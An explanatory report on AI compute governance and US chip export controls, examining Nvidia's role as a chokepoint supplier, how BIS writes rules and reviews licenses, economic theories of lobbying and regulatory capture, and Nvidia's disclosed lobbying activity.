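# Compute governance when the chokepoint firm is also a powerful lobbyist

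## What is compute governance, and which firms does it depend on?

Compute governance means influencing who can build or use powerful AI by tracking, allocating or restricting access to computing power, or "compute". Compute comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The United States has practiced one form of this governance since 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China. The policy is workable because a handful of companies design, make and operate nearly all such chips. The best known is Nvidia, which three engineers founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia is a chokepoint firm, meaning it supplies something that AI computing needs and that buyers cannot soon replace.

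### Why governments regulate chips rather than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who can combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for concentrating on compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a published copy can easily make another. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can disconnect a user, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Large clusters are hard to hide, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking and cooling. The chips also come from very few companies, because few are able to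 supply them.

These advantages may shrink. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, and some specialized models, including some in biology, need little compute. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect compute governance to work best on the developers of the most capable general models, who will keep needing the most chips as long as adding compute improves results.

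They sort the possible policies by what a government would gain. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using powerful AI. A government could require cloud companies to report very large jobs, or it could set up an international registry in which makers and resellers record every transfer of an AI chip. Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government could subsidize computing time for universities, ban exports to a rival, or create a reserve that buys most new chips and releases them at a chosen pace. Enforcement means using control over compute to stop or punish violations. A cloud company can suspend a customer today, and a future chip might carry a digital license that expires unless a regulator renews it. The authors call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and they disagree among themselves about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable.

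### The companies behind one chip

Nvidia designs the H200, a data center chip, but does not manufacture it. Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. (The figure of over 90% in Sastry and colleagues is for data center graphics processors only, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.) Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in *Data Insights* (2026) that shipments of Google's chip, the TPU, by its supplier Broadcom doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. In China, Nvidia had 55% of the market for AI accelerators in 2025 and Chinese chipmakers had 41%, according to IDC figures reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator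 market*. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington can require it to get a license before it sells. Nvidia could also add features that a government asked for to its designs, such as location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place where its owner says it is.

Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, meaning a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover all kinds of chips, but Stanford HAI credits TSMC with making almost all leading AI chips. A restriction applied at TSMC would therefore affect Nvidia's rivals as well as Nvidia. TSMC can refuse an order from a forbidden customer, and its production records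 would be the obvious starting point for a chip registry.

TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML therefore offers governments control over who can become a chipmaker. If the Netherlands refuses to license EUV machines for China, Chinese foundries must make their substitutes for Nvidia's chips with older equipment, which Sastry and colleagues describe as significantly less efficient. ASML cannot help a government screen the buyers of AI chips, because it never handles the chips and doesn't know who will use them.

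The H200 also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies dominate this market. SK hynix had 50% of it in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33%, according to Counterpoint Research estimates reported by SamMobile (2026). Samsung's share was 15% a year earlier, so market shares can change fast. A government that withholds this memory can hold back even a country that can make its own processors. This leverage may weaken, because the Chinese company CXMT has 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used in the stacks, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

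Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, and server brands such as Dell and Supermicro, then mount the chips in servers. Assembly is a poor chokepoint because several firms compete to do it, and a buyer refused by one can try another. It still matters for enforcement, because the assembler or its reseller often knows who the customer is when Nvidia does not. US export rules cover the finished computer as well as the bare chip.

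Most of the servers end up with hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. Most AI developers rent their chips. A cloud company bills them by the chip-hour, so it knows how much each customer uses, and it can end a customer's access at any moment, which Nvidia and TSMC cannot do once they have sold a chip.

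### Export licenses and the measurement of chips

An export control is a legal rule that forbids shipping a product to certain places or buyers, or requires a license, which is the government's permission for a particular export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for commercial goods. The seller applies for a license with details of the goods and the buyer, and BIS and other agencies decide. Their decision depends heavily on the review policy they apply. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and judge each application on stated conditions.

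In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be at most half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment leaves. The agencies can still reject an application that meets every condition. More powerful chips remain under the presumption of denial.

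To draw a line between chips, BIS needs a number for how powerful each one is. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the regulations define as follows, in the summary by the Compute Law Blog:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the whole chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers do when they advertise a chip's speed. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each of the numbers being multiplied.

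The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. That is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The result is about the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them about twice as fast. The older H100 has the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia designed the slower H20 for China to fit under earlier US limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. By this measure the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, close to the factor of six in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*.

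| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 6.0 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | – | 21,000 | 6.5 |

The formula leaves out the last column, memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Bandwidth matters most when a language model is generating text. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and if it is serving only one user, it spends most of its time waiting for them. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H200 can read them at most 69 times per second, an H20 57 times and an H100 48 times. The H20 would therefore generate text faster for this user than the H100,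 despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. Serving a single user is a limiting case. A chip that serves many users at once can do many calculations each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed matters again, as it does in training.

BIS dealt with this in the January 2026 rule, under which a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its "total DRAM bandwidth" is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X passes both tests, with a TPP about 1% under the limit. BIS also divides TPP by chip area to obtain "performance density", a measure it added in October 2023 because companies could otherwise have wired together many small chips to match a restricted one.

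In the January rule, BIS set no limit on two other things that make a chip useful, how quickly it exchanges data with neighboring chips and how much memory comes with it, though exporters must report both. Epoch AI counts the world's chips by their peak operations per second. In *AI Chip Sales*, it calls this the single most useful metric but warns that real performance can differ from the specification. TPP also describes only one chip at a time. A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, which is one reason a limit on total shipments matters.

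### Other uses, and the firms' interest

Several laws impose duties based on how much compute was used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

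Checking whether a developer has crossed a threshold like these depends on the chip companies. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about 30,000 H100s would take 97 days to reach 10^26 operations. A regulator who doubted a developer's figure would want to know how many chips ran and for how long. If the chips were rented, the cloud company has both numbers.

Governments can also make cloud companies check their customers, much as banks do. Executive Order 14110 called for such checks on foreign customers. The January 2026 rule applies the idea to Chinese buyers of the H200, who must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. Sastry and colleagues would have regulators set the terms of access and cloud companies carry them out, because the companies have a profit motive to grant too much access.

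The most ambitious use of compute governance is to verify international agreements. Countries that had agreed to limit their training runs would want evidence that the others were complying. Inspectors could compare the chips in a data center with a registry, or examine secure logs that show how much compute a job used without revealing its content. Nvidia and its rivals would have to design the logging into their chips, TSMC would have to account for every chip it made, and the cloud companies would have to let the inspectors in.

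Every version of compute governance needs the cooperation of the same few firms, which often lose sales by cooperating. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data center compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia is clearly not struggling without that business, but it shipped about 2.2 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to The Decoder, and losing a market of that size gives it an obvious reason to want the rules changed.

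In 2024, Sastry and colleagues warned that a cap on chip production could cut chipmakers' profits and bring "persistent political opposition to the quota by powerful firms". They added that corporations might attempt regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Export controls create the same conflict, because the government relies on Nvidia to make them work and Nvidia earns less when they do.

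## Why would a chokepoint firm have unusual political power?

Nvidia would earn more under looser export controls, but that alone doesn't explain why it might get them, since most companies that want a law changed don't succeed. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations of why some firms do. They mostly had railroads, oil refiners and banks in mind, but some of their explanations fit a chokepoint firm unusually well.

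### One large winner and many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a group wins a favorable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. This free-rider problem gets worse as the group grows. Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), notes that someone who acts alone in a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups can bargain over what each member contributes, while large ones need a way to reward members who contribute or punish those who don't, as a union does when membership is a condition of employment. Consumers and taxpayers mostly lack such rewards and punishments.

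An illustrative calculation shows how much this favors a single large seller. Suppose that opening a foreign market is worth $10 billion in profit to one chip company, and that lobbying for it costs $10 million. The lobbying breaks even when

increase in the chance of success × $10 billion = $10 million

so an increase of 0.1 percentage points is enough. If ten equal firms shared the profit, each would gain $1 billion, and a firm that lobbied alone would have to raise the chance by a full percentage point. If a thousand firms shared it, each would gain $10 million, and lobbying alone would break even only if it turned certain failure into certain success. Now suppose that the sales also do $20 billion of damage to American security, spread over 340 million people. That is about $59 each, which would hardly repay anyone for reading an export rule. The country would be $10 billion worse off,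 and only the company would have a financial reason to lobby.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points. But the calculation illustrates why a firm with as much at stake as Nvidia should lobby even if lobbying nearly always fails, so heavy lobbying isn't evidence that lobbying works.

A sole supplier has no free-rider problem when it lobbies, because it gets the whole benefit. Nvidia is close to being a sole supplier, but AMD also has a chip that qualifies under the January 2026 rule, so AMD would have gained from any lobbying by Nvidia that helped bring the rule about. Olson expected this pattern, in which the member with the most at stake acts alone and the others ride free, and called it the "exploitation of the great by the small".

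Olson's logic leaves out people who act for reasons other than their own gain. Export controls have committed supporters of that kind, many of them in national security, so the opposition to Nvidia is better organized than one would expect from the $59 figure.

### What politicians offer an industry, and what they hold back

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), explained why politicians grant favors to industries. Industries want things that only the state can provide, because only the state can coerce, and political parties need votes and money. Voters could punish a party for granting favors, but they vote rarely and on all issues at once, so it isn't worth their while to study a policy that costs each of them a little. But a representative who refuses favors to ten large industries can expect all ten to support a more obliging successor. Stigler concluded that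 "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

Some of Stigler's evidence comes from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from American railroads and every state limited truck weights. He found stricter limits in states with short average rail hauls, where trucks competed best with trains, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and could therefore replace the train. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, as he admitted. The claim that matters most for Nvidia is that a more concentrated industry can invest more in a campaign for legislation, and Stigler offered it only as a plausible conjecture.

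Export controls don't fit this theory well. Stigler was mostly describing industries that wanted regulation, often to keep competitors out, whereas Nvidia wants less of it. He regarded burdensome rules as exceptions, but the United States imposed the chip controls in 2022 on a rich and concentrated industry, which is hard to explain if industries usually get the regulation they want.

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, gave a reason why even a powerful industry gets less than it wants. In Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a politician chooses policy to maximize a majority, M:

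M = n × f − (N − n) × h

In the model, giving the beneficiaries of a policy more raises the net probability that each of them supports the politician, but by less and less. Each increase in the burden on everyone else raises the net probability that they oppose the politician by more and more. The politician stops when a further favor would lose as much support as it would win, which always happens before the industry's gain reaches its maximum.

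For chips, this suggests partial openings with conditions. The January 2026 rule, which limits chip performance and shipments, has that form. However, an official who cared only about the national interest might have written the same compromise to balance security and exports, so we can't infer the motive from the rule's terms.

Peltzman later defended a less absolute version of Stigler's insight, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that do good on balance can still favor large incumbents, because compliance costs weigh more on small firms. For example, many smaller American banks closed or merged after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. Similarly, Nvidia might dislike export controls but could still afford laboratory tests and customer checks more easily than a new chip designer could.

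### Why do firms spend so little?

The break-even calculation, in which 0.1 percentage points repay $10 million, seems to imply that companies with billions at stake should spend far more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about campaign money in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated it. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement. By one estimate, $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee, the fund through which American companies give to candidates, and only 4% of such committees' contributions to congressional candidates were near the legal limit.

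"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that campaign contributions buy very little. It surveys nearly 40 articles on whether contributions change votes in Congress, and three out of four results showed either no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. It also analyzes how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994, scored out of 100. The effect of contributions disappeared when each member was compared only with their own record in other years. In a simpler version of the analysis, a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30 points. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave $115 on average, and the paper argues that they gave to politics much as they would to a charity.

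Companies may make political contributions because small donations earn them an ordinary return. They may also hope to elect friendly candidates, or use political action committees to get around the free-rider problem. Executives may enjoy mixing with politicians. The explanation that best fits Nvidia is that money buys access, a chance to put information in front of a busy official. Interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, about ten times what their committees contributed, so they evidently valued access more than donations.

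Access doesn't guarantee influence, and Ansolabehere and colleagues found "surprisingly little evidence" that lobbying changes policy. They also cite a 1995 study by Hansen and Park, which found that an industry's contributions typically made no difference to its chances in antidumping and similar trade cases at the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency. All this evidence predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let corporations spend without limit on independent election advertising, but it is still a good reason not to assume that money influences export decisions.

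In the case of lobbying, diminishing returns are probably a simpler solution to the puzzle. Once a company's lobbyists have met every official who matters, another $10 million will produce few more useful meetings. If so, a company's spending is a poor guide to its influence.

### Influence through knowledge and dependence

Officials also want technical information from their meetings with Nvidia. BIS has to choose numerical limits for processing performance and memory bandwidth, and many of the people who best understand how a given limit would affect a data center work for Nvidia or its customers. Officials can hire their own experts, but the company will usually know first what its next chip can do and what its buyers want.

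This kind of advantage matters most when the public pays little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Corporate managers usually got the rules they preferred, because voters paid little attention and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers had much less control over the rules on executive pay, which made voters angry. Chip controls include both kinds of issue. A decision to sell the H200 to China makes headlines around the world, but hardly anyone outside the industry will argue over where to set the limit on memory bandwidth. If Culpepper is right, Nvidia should get its way more often on the technical details than on the headline decisions.

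A company may have political influence without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in every market democracy. Governments need investment and jobs to stay in office but can't order companies to provide them, so officials try to keep companies willing to invest and hire. They may drop a proposal before any company complains because they expect it to frighten investors. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same relationship between Tesla and the government of Brandenburg, the German state where the company built a factory. This influence is called structural power, and it is very hard to document because an official who never proposes a rule leaves no record of the decision.

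Lindblom's argument applies only partly to Nvidia. The company's forecast already assumes no data center revenue from China, so refusing a license doesn't threaten investment that depends on those sales. Business interests also differ, because American cloud companies buy the same chips and could lose supply to Chinese customers, a risk BIS addressed in the January 2026 rule. Officials have more reason to fear the strategic effects of a refusal, such as a faster Chinese effort to replace American chips.

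*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where the government's own power comes from. Many economic networks depend on a few hubs, which companies build for profit or efficiency. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off an adversary. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, began in 1973 because banks did not want to depend on a system owned by what is now Citibank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions used it, and the United States and its European allies could exclude a country's banks if they agreed to do so.

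The state needs both authority over the hub and laws and agencies that let it act. Farrell and Newman add that in some areas the US government "would face powerful domestic pushback". In the case of chips, much of the pushback comes from the hub itself, Nvidia. Unlike SWIFT, which is a cooperative run by financial institutions, Nvidia sells a product and loses a customer whenever Washington cuts one off. Nvidia's dominance gives the government leverage over China, but it also means that one company has a large profit at stake and holds much of the technical knowledge the government needs to use that leverage well.

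The company can also argue that restricting chip exports weakens the government's leverage over time, because it pushes the targeted country to develop alternatives. When Britain controlled the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, Germany tried to develop wireless communication instead. Chinese chipmakers already have a large share of their home market, and Nvidia can argue that every refused export license helps them. This argument is serious regardless of who makes it, but officials can't test it without risking that loss of leverage.

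### The state can threaten the firm

Dominance also makes a company an easy target for government action. Stigler called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry", and the threat is greatest for a firm that is easy to identify. BIS can write a performance limit that falls almost entirely on Nvidia's products, and other agencies can investigate the company as a monopolist. The European Commission investigated SWIFT, found in 1997 that it held a monopoly, and made it open its network to institutions it had turned away.

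Companies may spend money on politics to protect themselves. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe models in which legislators have the stronger bargaining position and can threaten regulation or hostile oversight unless companies contribute. Legislators can then collect a great deal of money without changing policy much. If these models are right, a rise in Nvidia's political spending could mean either that the company was gaining influence or that it was worried about regulation or oversight.

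Washington can carry its threats only so far. Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI compute, so a government that wants American companies to lead in AI would damage its own plans by seriously harming Nvidia. Nvidia and the government can hurt each other, and neither can easily replace the other.

### When does influence count as capture?

Companies are entitled to argue with their regulators, and sometimes they are right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word "capture" for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should meet three requirements:

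- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Showing that an industry benefited from a regulation isn't enough to prove capture. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who follows Stigler in deducing a regulation's purpose from its actual effects will always find winners. A revealing document isn't enough either. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to take the "railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it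 proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of regulatory capture "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best case, the board that kept new airlines out of the American market until the 1970s, is open to dispute. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) argues that capture is hard to establish because the claim depends on what policy would have been if it had served the public. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, then ask whether the industry moved policy away from them. That would help with chips, but it wouldn't settle the argument, because some people sincerely believe that selling chips to China serves American security by keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. They would call a looser rule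 a correction rather than capture.

Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They also distinguish capture that keeps out competitors, which was Stigler's main concern, from "corrosive" capture, in which the industry weakens the rules that bind it. Any capture of the chip controls by Nvidia would be corrosive. It could also be weak, since a loosened rule may still keep the most powerful chips out of China. In that case, repairing the rule would make more sense than abandoning it.

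## How are chip export rules made, and where can a firm press on them?

The American chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The Act lets the president restrict exports of commercial goods that have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues licenses. Other departments can contest a license or vote on whether to restrict a foreign buyer, and Congress can overrule any of these decisions by passing a law.

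### Writing the rules

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Anyone harmed by the final rule can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The 2018 Act's section on administrative procedure exempts export controls from both the comment process and this kind of court review. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but such claims rarely succeed.

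An earlier export law had the same exemption, but it also stated Congress's intent that rules appear "in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment" where practicable, according to Justia's *§ 4615. Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The matching section of the 2018 Act has no such passage, though the president must notify congressional committees in advance, according to PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but usually on an "interim final rule" that has already taken effect.

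The exemption keeps Nvidia from tying up an unwelcome limit in court for years, as a bank or a power company might, but it also keeps supporters of strict controls from suing when BIS loosens the rules. BIS didn't have to defend the idea in public before it moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. Most of the persuasion therefore happens in private before a rule comes out, which favors a company that regularly talks to senior officials.

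Outsiders see a rule's final text and BIS's explanation of it. Sometimes they see less, because BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. Zafar reports in *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* that the public learned in April 2025 that Nvidia needed a license to sell the H20 in China because Nvidia disclosed it to investors.

A rule that officials never issue leaves even less of a record. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China that President Trump had approved three times. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick's Chip Rules Could Boost Family Business* (2026), reported that Lutnick was writing chip rules himself. A client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, operates a data center in Malaysia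 and plans to serve a Chinese technology company from it. If these accounts are right, one cabinet member can decide whether a rule appears, and Nvidia's interests may not be the only private ones at stake.

### Reviewing a license

BIS refers license applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out what happens when they disagree. The chair of an Operating Committee, a Commerce official, considers the other departments' views but doesn't have to follow them. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, who decide by majority vote. The next appeal goes to a board of cabinet secretaries, who also vote, and the last goes to the president. Congress ordered a review of this system in the 2018 Act (CustomsMobile, *§ 4822. Review of interagency dispute resolution process*).

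An objection therefore stops a license only if a department is willing to take the dispute higher. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In some cases he told them to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to two people cited in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). An appeal would probably have failed, because the final decision was Trump's and he had already approved H200 sales to China in December 2025.

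A chip company can make its case to the officials who review its export license applications, but it gains more if it persuades the president to change the policy they apply. Federal law keeps the applications confidential, so the public depends on leaks and on what companies tell investors for information about them. In November 2026, for example, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call that the company had stopped selling licensed H200-family chips to China.

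### Listing a foreign buyer

The government can also target particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can receive controlled goods only under a license. The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an organization, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Any member can propose a change, according to BIS.

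The committee also keeps a list of "validated end-users", trusted foreign buyers that can receive certain goods without individual licenses. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a buyer but only a majority to remove one. The voting rules for both lists favor restriction, because a single department can keep a company on the Entity List or off the validated end-user list.

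Nvidia's best chance to protect a customer comes before the committee acts. When four departments vote, a listing needs three votes, so two doubtful departments can block it. Once a customer is on the list, it can write to the chair to ask for removal, but every department must agree. The public sees the names the committee adds, with brief reasons, but not the proposals it rejects.

The Commerce Department consults the other departments before it changes the performance limits for chips, but none of them has a vote that could stop the change.

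### Going to Congress

Congress can write a chip limit into law that BIS can't remove. Lawmaking is also the most open part of the process, since bills and recorded votes are public and companies must name the bills they lobby on. Nvidia's 2025 disclosures listed the Chip Security Act and the annual defense bill, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, so a company has several chances to stop it. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described Nvidia's success in keeping the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defense bill.

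Lawmakers can also question a company's executives. On December 1, 2026, they questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, for nearly 12 hours. Tim Teter, its general counsel, appeared the next day. Teter oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026), so he is responsible for both the company's compliance with export rules and its lobbying to change them.

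### Nvidia's disclosed lobbying

Before 2023, Nvidia said little in public about politics and spent little on lobbying, as Fortune (2025) noted. Legis1 counted $5.31 million in disclosed lobbying spending from 2015 through the third quarter of 2025, with $3.46 million of it in the first three quarters of 2025.

Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million in lobbying spending for all of 2025. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives a figure for the second quarter of 2026. The table shows selected quarters.

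| Quarter | Nvidia's disclosed lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $160,000, to two outside firms | Zafar |
| Q1 2025 | Nearly $1 million | Zafar |
| Q2 2025 | About $0.6 million | Remainder of Legis1's nine-month total |
| Q3 2025 | $1.9 million | Legis1 |
| Q4 2025 | About $1.5 million | Pritchard's annual total minus Legis1's nine months |
| Q2 2026 | $1.25 million | Stan |

Lobbying spending rose sharply in 2025, when Nvidia lost and then regained permission to sell some chips in China. Much of the spending may therefore have been defensive.

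Totals also vary by source. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three figures in Stan's article add up to $4.4 million. POGO probably also counted reports from outside lobbying firms. A company's own report is supposed to include what it pays such firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice.

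### Whose $10.5 million?

On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to keep the industry able to sell technology to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, whose board he has long sat on.

Nvidia did not supply all of this money. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), which summarizes the CBS report, puts the association's lobbying for 2025 at $1.8 million, of which outside firms received $250,000. Nvidia's $4.97 million that year was a little under half of the total. Pritchard could not find the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. It could be fees to outside firms or spending from other years. Congress.wiki lists four filings from the Nickles Group, one of Nvidia's outside firms, totaling $320,000,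 or $80,000 each. At that rate, $3.7 million would pay for about 46 quarterly contracts, so outside fees from 2025 alone probably don't explain the gap unless other firms charged far more.

Some of the identifiable money also went to lobbying on other issues. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied on competition policy, quantum computing and energy as well as export controls, and the association lobbied for federal research funding. The $10.5 million is therefore a poor estimate of what anyone spent lobbying on chip sales to China.

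Former insiders' accounts of the association are more revealing than the total. One former official told CBS News that Teter had co-opted the association to oppose stricter controls, and a former official of another industry group said Teter came to dominate it. Nvidia states in its public policy document that sitting on a trade association's board doesn't mean it agrees with the association's positions. That doesn't address the accusation that the association adopted Nvidia's position. If it did, officials heard one company's view presented as that of a whole industry, including firms that may have had little to gain from it. But the accusers are anonymous and may simply have lost an argument inside the association.

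### Access, hiring and gifts

Three people familiar with Teter's communications told CBS News that he spoke to top officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Huang has dealt with the president directly. He met Trump and then Republican senators on December 3, 2025 (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Trump approved H200 sales to China that month, after what The Information called intense lobbying by Huang. Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of its H200 sales there.

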